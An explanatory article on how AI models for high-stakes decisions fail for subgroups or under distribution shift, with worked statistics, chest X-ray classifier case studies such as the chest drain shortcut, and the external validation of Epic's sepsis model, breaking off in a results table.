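# Subgroup unreliability and opacity in AI used for high-stakes decisions

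## Averages, subgroups, shifted data and opaque models

Hospitals, police forces, welfare offices, lenders and employers use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a scan, a police stop, a benefit check, a loan or an interview. The AI is usually a statistical model, a program that a developer fits to past records and that turns the facts an organisation holds about a person into a score or a category. Developers tend to report a model's quality as one number, an average over everyone in a test. That number can be good while the model fails badly for one group of people, and it can become wrong for everyone when the model is used on data unlike the records it was fitted to. These failures are harder to find when nobody can check how the model works, a condition researchers call opacity. A model can be opaque because it is secret, because it is too complex to follow, or because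 its users lack the training to understand it.

A decision is high-stakes when a mistake costs the person concerned something serious and hard to restore, such as health, liberty, income or a job. It is regulated when a law puts duties on whoever makes the decision or supplies the tool for it. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, collected laws that require someone to audit an algorithm, meaning to check it systematically against stated criteria. These laws cover different things, so a decision can be high-stakes without any duty to audit. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires an impact assessment before any high-risk processing of personal data, while the EU AI Act sets duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. New York City's Local Law 144 covers only employment decisions, and Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers only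 decisions by federal institutions. The US Algorithmic Accountability Act would have covered "critical decisions" in general, but it was still a bill when Cen and Alur wrote.

### The measures

Suppose a hospital runs a model on 10,000 patients to find those who have a certain disease. In this example, which uses invented counts, 9,000 patients belong to group A and 1,000 to group B. Each group is a subgroup, meaning any part of the population on which the model is used. A subgroup can be defined by a personal trait, a type of disease, a site, a device or a combination of these.

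| | Patients | Cases flagged | Cases missed | Non-cases flagged | Non-cases not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 9,000 | 760 | 140 | 810 | 7,290 |
| Group B | 1,000 | 40 | 60 | 90 | 810 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 800 | 200 | 900 | 8,100 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags, here 800 of 1,000, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 8,100 of 9,000, or 90%. The other 10% of non-cases are false alarms, and this share is called the false positive rate. Specificity is 90% in both groups, but sensitivity is 84% in group A and 40% in group B, so a doctor who reads only the bottom row cannot tell that the model misses most of the sick patients in group B. The gap in error rates is much smaller, 11% in group A and 15% in group B, because nine in ten patients are healthy and the model is equally accurate on healthy patients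 in both groups.

Most models produce a score, and someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the hospital acts. A lower threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms. If the score is meant as a risk, it should also be calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the people with a score of 20% should turn out to have the disease. Suppose the model in the table gives a score of 47% to everyone it flags and 2.4% to everyone else. These scores are calibrated for the hospital as a whole, since 800 of the 1,700 flagged patients and 200 of the other 8,300 have the disease. But in group B, only 31% of the flagged patients have the disease, and 7% of the unflagged patients do, nearly three times the risk their score indicates.

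The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a random case gets a higher score than a random non-case, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC calculated from the table is 0.85 for everyone, 0.87 for group A and 0.65 for group B. The AUC measures only ranking and does not depend on the threshold, so it does not show how many cases a hospital will miss at a particular threshold.

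### How the average hides a group

Many measures are averages over people, as Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, note. For any such measure the overall figure is a weighted sum:

overall error = sum over groups of (share of population × error in the group)

Suppose a model errs on 4% of the people in a large group and 30% of those in a small one. If the large group makes up 95% of the population, the overall error rate is 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 30% = 5.3%. The small group's 30% error rate adds only 1.5 percentage points to the total. If a second organisation buys the same model and uses it unaltered where the small group makes up 30% of the population, the overall error rate more than doubles, to 0.70 × 4% + 0.30 × 30% = 11.8%.

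The smaller a group is, the less its errors affect a model's average accuracy. In a well-known set of celebrity photographs used to test whether a model can recognise hair colour, blond men make up 1% of the pictures, according to *Mind the GAP* (2024). A model that got every blond man wrong and everyone else right would score 99%. Researchers who work on this problem therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group, alongside the average.

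Sensitivity uses the same formula, except that the weights are each group's share of the true cases, so a group with few recorded cases has little weight even if it has many members.

### Routes to subgroup failure

A model's training data may include too few examples of a group. Fitting a model reduces its total error on the training records, so a group that supplies 1% of the records has little effect on the result. *Change is Hard* (2023) distinguishes groups that are rare in the training data from groups that are absent from it and first appear when the model is in use. Nothing in training ensures that the model will perform well on an absent group.

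A model may also learn a shortcut that works only for the majority. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) explains that this happens when a feature accompanies the outcome in the training data without causing it, and the model relies on that feature instead of the real signs. In chest X-rays, such features can include the patient's position in the scanner and even the font of the text on the image, according to work that *Mind the GAP* cites. If most sick patients lie down for the scan, a model can do well by detecting the position, but it then misses sick patients who stand.

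The target label, the recorded outcome that a developer trains the model to predict, may mean different things in different groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical hospital that uses readmission within 30 days as a stand-in for a patient's need for extra care. If patients in one district live so far from the hospital that they stay at home when they fall ill again, the records will show few readmissions and the model will give these patients low scores. Testing the model against the same records would not reveal the error. Pfohl and colleagues make the general point that nobody can detect this type of error from the data alone, without knowing how the bias arose.

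Finally, an organisation may apply one threshold to groups whose scores are spread differently. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. Its AUC was almost the same for Black patients (0.86) and White patients (0.85), but it detected 60% of the cases among Black patients and 43% among White patients. It also raised more false alarms among Black patients (11% of non-cases, against 6% among White patients).

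Performance can differ between groups in this last way even when the model is good. Suppose that everyone's true risk is either 10% or 60%, that the model predicts each person's risk exactly, and that the hospital acts on patients whose risk is above 50%. In one group, half the people have a 60% risk. Of every 100 members, 35 fall ill and the model flags 30 of them, a sensitivity of 86%. In another group, only a fifth have a 60% risk. Of every 100 members, 20 fall ill and the model flags 12 of them, a sensitivity of 60%. No developer could have predicted better from the same information. Largely for this reason, Pfohl and colleagues argue that equal performance is an unreliable test of fairness when the groups' circumstances really differ.

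The argument limits what we can conclude about the developer from a gap, but 40% of sick people in the second group still go unflagged. Flagging more of them requires better information or a lower threshold, and a lower threshold raises the group's false positive rate. Such conflicts between measures of fairness also arose with Amsterdam's welfare fraud model, discussed later.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

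When the second organisation in the example above took over the model, it applied the unchanged model to a different population. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a developer used to build a model and the data the model is used on. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines it as any change in the joint distribution of the inputs X and the outcome Y. The main kinds of shift differ in which part of that distribution changes.

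In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relationship between inputs and outcome stays the same. For example, a hospital may start to see older patients, while the risk for a patient of a given age with given symptoms is unchanged. A model that is accurate at all ages will remain accurate after the shift, but one trained on very few older patients may not.

The outcome can become more or less common. If the model in the table, with its sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 90%, is used in a clinic where 2% of patients have the disease instead of 10%, both figures can stay the same, but the share of flagged patients who are ill drops from 47% to 14% because there are far more healthy patients for each ill one. The model's scores are then out of calibration. This kind of shift is the easiest to correct. As *Shift Happens* describes, anyone who knows the new frequency can recompute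 the probabilities with Bayes' theorem, provided that ill and healthy patients each still look the way they did before.

The relation between inputs and outcome can also change. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of a sudden turn in the economy or in loan policy. Borrowers with the same income and debts as last year's now default more often, so the old scores are wrong by an unknown amount, and no formula can correct them without new outcome data. This kind of shift is also the slowest to notice. A lender can see immediately that its applicants have become younger, but it has to wait months or years to learn that applicants of the same type have stopped repaying.

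These differences can exist between two subgroups as well as between two years. Pfohl and colleagues apply them to subgroups and conclude that adding group membership to a model does not improve it if the groups differ only in their inputs. They also conclude that a model without that information cannot be the best available for both groups if the relation between inputs and outcomes differs between them.

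### Why subgroup tests are hard

The obvious safeguard is to count the errors in each group separately, and the usual obstacle is a shortage of people to count. An estimate of sensitivity comes with a 95% margin of about

± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the sensitivity and n the number of true cases in the group. With 50 cases and a sensitivity of 80%, the margin is about 11 points, so the true figure could plausibly be 69% or 91%. With 1,000 cases the margin is about 2.5 points. Halving it always takes four times as many cases.

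Sensitivity is measured only on people who have the condition, so a group can look large enough and still include too few of them. Bissoto and colleagues had 711 test images of severely obese patients. These were enough to estimate the model's accuracy to within 3 percentage points but its sensitivity only to within 8, because most of the images showed hearts of normal size.

Checking calibration takes even more data. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 studies of 100 patients each for a covid-19 model whose predictions were exactly right by construction. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk ranged from 0 to about 30%. A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 people with the outcome and 100 without. But Riley and colleagues calculated that an external validation of this model (a test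 on data from a place or time not used to build it) needed 949 patients, 408 of them with the outcome. A hospital that wanted the same precision for a group with a similar spread of risk that makes up 5% of its patients would have to collect about 19,000 records.

Subgroups shrink quickly when traits are combined. Herlihy and colleagues use a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients, which includes 2,689 women. Of these women, 620 are over 80, and only 6 of those 620 are Hispanic. Combining gender, age and ethnicity produces 32 groups, 8 of them with fewer than 10 people and nearly half with fewer than 25. If none of the people in a group of six had the outcome, measures such as sensitivity can't be calculated for that group. Analysts commonly drop such small groups or merge them into "other", and either choice hides a failure in one of them.

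Testing many groups also produces false alarms. Someone who compares 32 groups with the rest at the usual 5% level should expect one or two "significant" gaps by chance, even if the model treats all the groups alike. The opposite mistake, which is at least as dangerous, is to conclude that a gap is small because a test on a group with 50 cases found no significant difference.

There are partial remedies. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox, lets the user set a minimum group size, attaches a confidence interval to every figure, and ranks gaps by both their size and the strength of the evidence. Herlihy and colleagues use a regression that estimates the result for elderly Hispanic women partly from other elderly people, other Hispanic people and other women. On two public data sets, it was considerably more accurate than using each group's data alone, especially for small groups. However,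 it introduces some bias towards what related groups have in common, so it is most likely to smooth away a failure peculiar to one tiny group. These methods all need a label that records who belongs to the group. Without one, the failure goes unseen, a problem known as hidden stratification that chest X-ray classifiers illustrate.

### Three sources of opacity

No one will test a model on a group, even one with thousands of cases, if the people with a reason to do so lack access to the model or the skill to examine it. In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, and *The Tyranny of Data?* (Lepri, Staiano and colleagues, 2016) proposes a remedy for each.

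Secrecy means that a company or government deliberately keeps its model to itself. Lepri and colleagues suggest laws that push decision-makers towards open-source systems, but concede that strong interests are an obstacle. Secrecy prevents outside checks by a regulator, a buyer, a journalist or the person who received the decision. The developer can still study the model's mistakes, as *Is it ethical to avoid error analysis?* (2017) points out. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, explain why outsiders struggle to make up for the lack of access. Rivals can buy a factory's product and take it apart, but a decision system produces thousands of separate decisions, each known to one person, and often only the organisation that made them can evaluate them together.

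Cofone and Strandburg also argue that the usual defences of secrecy justify less of it than companies claim. Publishing error rates by group reveals no trade secrets and does not help applicants game the system. They propose that a large gap between groups should create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the organisation would have to rebut. The proposal depends on sound error rates, which are not always available. For example, a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

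A model can be opaque because it is complex. A neural network may combine its inputs through millions of learned numbers, so even its developers cannot follow how it gets from a record to a score. An expert therefore cannot read the model and see in advance that it relies on the wrong feature, but can still count its errors, since that requires only inputs, outputs and true outcomes. Lepri and colleagues recommend interpretable models, which are simple enough for a person to follow, even if they are somewhat less accurate. Cofone and Strandburg reply that the loss of accuracy varies and is often small, and that the organisation chooses whether to use a complex model and may find one convenient. The alternative to an interpretable model is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the fact.

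A model can be public and fairly simple but still opaque to a nurse or caseworker who acts on its score without the training to understand it. This weakens the check at the point of use, where someone might otherwise notice that a patient is not the type the model handles well. Lepri and colleagues propose education and independent experts who advise the people affected. Opacity from lack of training is not sharply separate from opacity due to complexity. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) notes that a competent person who could understand a system in principle may be unable to do so in practice because it has too many connections to trace.

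Fixing one source of opacity can leave the others in place. Publishing the code of a large neural network ends the secrecy but doesn't help a nurse understand the model. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) argues that explanations can help with complexity and lack of training, but that intentional secrecy is hard to solve.

How much access an auditor needs depends on the question. Cen and Alur argue that auditors should have at least black-box access, meaning they can submit inputs of their choice and observe the outputs. With a labelled test set, this is enough to measure sensitivity in each group, but not to show what the developer intended or whether the developer followed good practice. Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, want auditors to also see the model's inner workings, documents, data and the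 developer's own test results. The two positions are closer than that title suggests, since Cen and Alur accept that black-box access will not always be enough. For subgroup failures, the documents may matter more than the inner workings, because an auditor who can only query the hospital's model may never learn that its scores predict readmission rather than need.

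## Chest X-ray classifiers and the patient groups nobody labelled

A chest X-ray classifier is a neural network that takes an X-ray image and scores it for one or more findings, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. Developers train it on old images, often hundreds of thousands, each labelled for whether the finding was present. These labels are usually coarse. "Lung cancer", for example, covers solid and partly solid tumours, in the centre of the lung or near its edge. If a classifier misses most tumours of one type, that is a case of hidden stratification, a term from *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020). The paper argues that the problem is especially dangerous in medicine because serious forms of a disease tend to be rarer than mild ones, so the mild forms dominate the classifier's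 average performance.

### Three ways to look for a hidden group

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three methods for finding subtypes on which a model performs poorly. In schema completion, an expert lists the subtypes in advance and labels them in the test data, which gives exact figures but only for subtypes the expert thought of. In error auditing, a radiologist looks for common features among the images the model got wrong. This takes less work, but the radiologist may miss a rare subtype. In algorithmic measurement, a clustering program sorts similar images into groups and the developer compares the groups' error rates. This can find a subtype only if the program can separate its images from the rest.

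They first tried schema completion on CIFAR-100, a collection of 60,000 everyday photographs in 20 broad classes, each made up of five narrower ones. A network trained only on the broad classes was sometimes more than 30 percentage points less accurate on a narrow class than on the broad class containing it. When they removed three quarters of the dolphin photographs from the training data, accuracy fell by 14 points on dolphins but by only 4 on marine mammals, the broad class that includes them. Mislabelling a quarter of the mountain photographs similarly lowered accuracy by 17 points on mountains but by only 5 on their broad class.

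A hip fracture model for pelvic X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital had an AUC of 0.994 and detected 98% of 643 fractures, but only 91% of the 81 cervical fractures (an uncommon type) and 90% of the 38 subtle ones. With so few subtle fractures, the margin of error for that group is nearly 10 points, so the size of its gap is uncertain. The AUCs for these subtypes did not differ significantly from the overall AUC, so a developer who checked only AUC would have seen no problem.

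A model can perform poorly on a hidden group even when that group is common. In MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", degenerative joint disease was the most common of the three subtypes examined. The model's AUC was 0.76 for this subtype, compared with 0.91 overall and 0.98 for metal implants, the rarest subtype. Metal is easy to see on an X-ray, while signs of joint wear are faint, and only 60% of the degenerative cases had originally been labelled abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubt that this failure would harm patients, since joint wear is rarely urgent.

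### The chest drain

They were much more worried about pneumothorax, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall, and which can be fatal if untreated. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. The team took an existing model for CXR-14, a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays, and a radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes. Many of the pneumothoraces the model had missed were in patients without a drain.

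The team then labelled the drains in the test images. 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain. The model's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without. At a threshold that wrongly flagged half the images without a pneumothorax, it detected 99% of cases with a drain and 85% of those without. The model therefore worked better on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated than on those who still needed a diagnosis.

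The abstract reports relative performance gaps of over 20%, while the introduction says up to 20%. Between pneumothorax cases with and without a chest drain, the difference in AUC is 18% of the higher figure or 22% of the lower one. The shortcut may not explain all of this difference, because small untreated pneumothoraces are hard to see and radiologists often miss them too.

Clustering revealed the same division without any drain labels. The team grouped the pneumothorax images by the features the network had computed from them, then picked two clusters with very different error rates. Drains appeared in 84% of the images in the low-error cluster and 17% of those in the high-error cluster. On MURA, the same procedure produced clusters with almost equal shares of metal implants (29% and 26%), so it would not have revealed the failure there.

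### A model that recognised the hospital

A model can also learn a shortcut from the place where a patient is X-rayed. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) covers 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the Mount Sinai images but only about 1% of those from the other two sources. A model trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

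Much of the higher figure came from telling the two hospitals apart. When Zech and colleagues tested the same model on each hospital separately, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. In the combined data, about 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the non-cases came from NIH. A randomly drawn case and non-case therefore have a 73% chance of coming from Mount Sinai and NIH respectively. A rule that gives every Mount Sinai patient a high score and every NIH patient a low one ranks all those pairs correctly, although it uses no information about the lungs. Counting ties as half, its calculated AUC is about 0.86, and the measured value was 0.861.

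A network can easily learn which hospital an X-ray comes from. One trained to do this was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images, partly because of details such as the markers that show left and right.

To test whether differences in prevalence caused the problem, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how common pneumonia was at each. With equal rates, the model did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the model did better at the training hospitals but not in Indiana. Models trained at a single hospital also showed no significant loss in Indiana, but the Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to rule out a real loss.

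Covid-19 models had the same weakness. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021) reports that its models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospital systems. Models trained on a collection from a single region also did poorly on outside images, although the researchers had expected such a collection to contain fewer shortcuts.

### Missed illness in under-served groups

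Some of the subgroups that classifiers fail are defined by traits that hospitals do record. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three public X-ray collections, separately and combined, totalling 707,626 images. They measured underdiagnosis, the share of sick patients a model labels "no finding". In triage, these patients go to the back of the queue.

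In MIMIC-CXR, a Boston collection and the only one that recorded race and insurance, underdiagnosis was more common among women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Patients in two of these groups often had even higher rates. Hispanic women, for example, were underdiagnosed more often than White women. In the NIH collection, however, the rates were highest among men and people over 80. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suggest that this difference is partly due to small numbers, and note that the NIH hospital admits only patients with an illness it is studying.

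The groups with more missed illness generally had fewer false alarms. The researchers conclude that the models tended to classify these patients as healthy, since random errors would have raised both rates. However, as explained earlier, a single threshold can produce this pattern even with a good model if illness is less common in some groups. This could explain part of the result for patients under 20, who were ill much less often than older patients. The labels may also be unreliable, because software extracted them from radiologists' reports and nobody had checked its accuracy by group. If doctors had underdiagnosed some groups, the labels would repeat the error.

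The direction of a gap can also change with the task and the data. In the previous section's heart study by Bissoto and colleagues, which covered a single condition in a collection from Stanford, the model detected a larger share of cases among Black patients than among White patients.

Larger models have not removed the problem. A vision-language foundation model learns from a broad set of images paired with text and can then be used for many tasks. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) applied the "no finding" test to one on the Boston images. Underdiagnosis rates differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. With more than 25,000 in each group, chance cannot explain the gap. But illness is far more common at 80 than at 30, so using a single threshold may again explain part of it. As in 2021,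 groups with more missed illness had fewer false alarms.

### Equal scores, different failures

A developer who trains several models and keeps the one with the best test result may be unable to tell which of them relies on a shortcut. Suppose, with invented figures, that 800 of the 1,000 pneumothoraces in a test set have already been treated with a chest drain. Model A detects 95% of the cases with a drain and 60% of those without, for a total of 760 + 120 = 880. Model B detects 88% of both, for a total of 704 + 176 = 880. Both models have a sensitivity of 88%, but model A misses 80 of the 200 untreated patients and model B misses 24.

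In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues named this problem underspecification. Many different settings of a large network's learned numbers fit the training data about equally well, and details such as the random starting values determine which one the developer gets. The resulting models also score about the same on the ordinary test set, because it comes from the same source as the training data and contains the same shortcuts. More test images of the same kind would not help tell the models apart. To do that, someone has to label the drains or collect images in which drains and pneumothorax are no longer correlated.

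For *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on the Boston collection, varying the task, the training method, its settings and the random start. With ordinary training, the share of enlarged hearts that the models missed differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Other models with similar AUCs had almost no gap, so the overall AUC is a poor guide to the size of the gap. The differences between models came largely from deliberate changes in the training method, so they do not show how much random starts alone would matter.

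### Letting a program form the groups

Error auditing depends on what a radiologist happens to notice, and in 2020 clustering had worked on some collections and failed on others. Bissoto and colleagues (2026) tested automatic subgroup discovery on a much larger scale, using CheXpertPlus, a set of 223,228 chest X-rays with over 80 recorded facts about patients and images. Makers of approved devices usually report on far fewer. The researchers trained their heart model on 80% of the images, used 10% to form the groups and kept 22,281 for testing.

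They ran each image through CLIP, a general model trained on ordinary pictures and text, which turns an image into a list of numbers so that similar images get similar lists. They shortened these lists and added the heart model's own score for each image. A Gaussian mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of overlapping clouds, then divided the images into 15 groups, a number fixed in advance. It looks for the groups that make the data most probable, where each image contributes

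sum over groups of P(group) × P(image features | group) × P(score | group)^γ

The exponent γ controls how much the heart model's score counts. The method uses no diagnoses, so a hospital could sort new images before anyone had confirmed who was ill.

| | 17 groups from recorded traits | 15 groups found by clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Images per group | 711 to 18,894 | 223 to 4,354 |
| Share with an enlarged heart | 10% to 24% | 8% to 61% |
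| Accuracy | 80% to 94% | 61% to 92% |
| Sensitivity | 39% to 60% | 10% to 98% |

The accuracy range for the clusters comes from the results section of the paper. The abstract gives 61% to 90%.

Differences in prevalence explain most of that range. Over the whole test set, the model correctly classified 47% of enlarged hearts (its sensitivity) and 94% of healthy ones (its specificity). If those rates held in every group, accuracy would be 0.08 × 47% + 0.92 × 94% = 90% in a group with 8% enlarged hearts, and 0.61 × 47% + 0.39 × 94% = 65% in a group with 61%. Bissoto and colleagues acknowledge the effect of prevalence and use sensitivity, specificity and AUC to show that it is not the whole explanation.

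However, the clusters depend partly on the model's own scores, which directly affects their sensitivity. If the images were sorted only by whether the model flagged them, any model would have 100% sensitivity among the flagged images and 0% among the rest. The cluster with 98% sensitivity is close to this extreme. Its specificity is 2%, so the model flagged almost every image in it. It was also the only cluster whose AUC differed significantly from that of the other images. Part of the range from 10% to 98% therefore comes from how the clusters were formed, and comparing it directly with the 39% to 60% for recorded traits exaggerates the advantage of clustering. The two methods were closer in how many groups had significantly different sensitivity, with 7 of 15 clusters and 6 of 17 recorded groups.

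Some clusters still look like real failures. In one where men and patients with a high body mass index were overrepresented, the model flagged 10% of the enlarged hearts and 5% of the others, so a flag was weak evidence of an enlarged heart. Checking either trait alone would not have revealed this, since sensitivity was 48% among all men and 47% among severely obese patients. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that a radiologist could read such images without relying on the model.

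The clusters matched how the image was taken more closely than patients' traits. Side and front images mostly fell into separate clusters, as did front images taken with the X-ray beam passing from back to front and from front to back. Front-to-back images make the heart look larger, and the model detected 46% of enlarged hearts on them, compared with 59% on back-to-front images. Other clusters had no clear explanation. Two contained many patients with tubes or other support devices, but sensitivity was 39% in one and 15% in the other, and nothing in the records explained the difference.

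The researchers also planted a known fault by adding bright vertical lines and a hospital tag to images, mostly those showing an enlarged heart, and training a new model on the result. Clustering separated all four combinations of line and tag, but these marks were designed to be conspicuous. When the team replaced CLIP with a version trained on biomedical images, the gaps were about as large but the groups were different. Sensitivity was 17% in one new group of mainly older patients, compared with 45% among all patients over 60. Clustering can direct an expert to images worth examining, but other groupings are possible and the list it produces is incomplete.

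### A pneumothorax model that held up

A developer can label subtypes before training instead of searching for hidden groups afterwards. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested Annalise CXR, a commercial product trained on labels for 124 findings, including chest drains. Three chest radiologists labelled 2,557 test examinations. The AUC for simple pneumothorax, which does not push the heart and windpipe aside, was 0.981 overall and 0.986 in patients without a drain. The 2020 model's AUC for patients without a drain was only 0.77. Annalise CXR also performed well in patients without fractures, patients without air under the skin, and patients who were not upright.

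The AUC dropped most, to 0.968, among patients lying down or half sitting. The training labels covered the other three groups but not this one, and Seah and colleagues regard the result as circumstantial evidence that detailed labels help. But a pneumothorax is also harder to see when the patient is lying down, and the comparison did not include the same model trained without the detailed labels.

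The developer, Annalise.ai, paid for the study, and nine of its eleven authors were employees or on secondment there. Luke Oakden-Rayner, who led the 2020 study, was one of the other two. The test images came from the same population as the training data, so the result does not show how the product performs at an unfamiliar hospital. Only 65 examinations showed a simple pneumothorax without a drain. The study also reported AUC and not sensitivity, and AUC had not revealed a difference in missed cases in the hip fracture data. Still, a gap as large as the one found in 2020 would have been obvious, so the drain shortcut is avoidable.

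### Training for the worst-off group

A developer who knows the groups can also change what the model is trained to minimise. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of how wrong the model's outputs are. Worst-group training minimises the loss for the group where it is highest.

The model from the previous section errs on 4% of a large group and 30% of a small one, for an average of 5.3%. Suppose a second model errs on 6% and 12% of the same groups, for an average of 6.3%. If we use error rates as the loss, ordinary training selects the first model and worst-group training selects the second. In practice, worst-group training tracks each group's loss and gives more weight to records from the group with the highest loss.

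To do this, it needs a group label for every training record. If nobody has labelled the drains, it cannot calculate a separate loss for "pneumothorax without a drain". Training for the worst-off sex or age group will not necessarily help patients without drains, because they are spread across all sexes and age groups. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Hidden Stratification*, therefore proposed a way to measure and improve performance in the worst subclass without subclass labels.

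Bissoto and colleagues tried this with one of their clusters, in which the heart model did badly and many patients had pacemakers. They used cluster membership as the group label and retrained the model with GroupDRO, a standard method of worst-group training. On 200 test images with separate pacemaker labels, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) for pacemaker cases rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. This improvement is smaller than the margin of error for an accuracy of 70% measured on 200 images, which is about 6 points, though testing both models on the same images makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

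### Corrected models at a new hospital

Such corrections can work well when patients' groups are recorded and the test images come from the same hospital as the training images. Yang and colleagues compared ordinary training with GroupDRO and several other methods. One of these, DANN, uses a second network to predict the patient's group from the features the disease model computes, and training penalises the disease model when the prediction is correct. GroupDRO and DANN both closed the gaps between groups in missed illness with little loss of AUC. But for the "no finding" label, models with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration.

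The team then tested the models on X-rays from other hospitals. Models with a higher AUC in Boston also had a higher AUC elsewhere, but models with smaller fairness gaps in Boston did not always have smaller gaps elsewhere. For each of 16 combinations of disease and patient trait, the researchers calculated the correlation between a model's gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere. For fluid around the lungs and age, the correlation was 0.98, so a correction that worked in Boston would probably work elsewhere too. For pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations and positive but below 0.5 in three more. Stanford's was the only outside collection that recorded race, so the comparisons involving race depend on it alone.

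One model wrongly labelled sick women and sick men "no finding" at almost the same rate at Stanford, where the researchers had trained it. On the Boston images, that error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, opening a gap of 3.2 points. A correction based on Stanford data could not have prevented this, because there was almost no gap there to correct. Amsterdam's attempt to correct a welfare fraud model, described later, also failed in use.

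A hospital buying a model usually has to choose before it has enough labelled images of its own to test for gaps between patient groups. Yang and colleagues looked for a measure that developers could compute on their own data to predict a model's fairness on external data. Across 42 combinations of external dataset, disease and patient trait, choosing the model whose internal features revealed least about the patient's group worked better on average than choosing the one with the smallest gap on the developer's data. DANN, which removes group information during training, gave the smallest gaps on external data. But the approach is unsuitable where a trait directly affects the disease, as sex does in breast cancer. It also requires access to the model's internal features, so a hospital that receives only scores cannot use it.

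## A sepsis alert that hospitals could not inspect

A hospital that receives only a model's scores can still compare them with what later happens to its patients. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about a third of the people who die in US hospitals have it. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the first signs are vague. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model, a program meant to warn staff in time. In 2021 researchers published what they described as the first independent test of it.

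### How the score spread

By 2021, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used Epic's software, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The sepsis model came with the records system, so hospitals that already used Epic could adopt it without building their own. Epic counted 170 customers for the model, representing hundreds of hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

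The first version is a penalised logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. The inputs include laboratory results, medication and facts about the patient. Epic fitted the weights to more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The software recalculates the score several times an hour and raises an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chose. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8.

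A statistician could follow a formula of this kind, so the model was opaque because it was proprietary, not because it was complex. Epic said its customers had "complete transparency" into the model. But the evidence of its accuracy was a company information sheet, which gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The Michigan researchers objected that vendors' confidential performance documents, which no journal had reviewed, might not reflect performance in practice.

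### The Michigan test

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the scores with the outcomes of 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, and found an AUC of 0.63. They report how many stays had sepsis, how many had an alert at a threshold of 6, and how many septic patients the model missed. The other figures in this table follow from these by subtraction.

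| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

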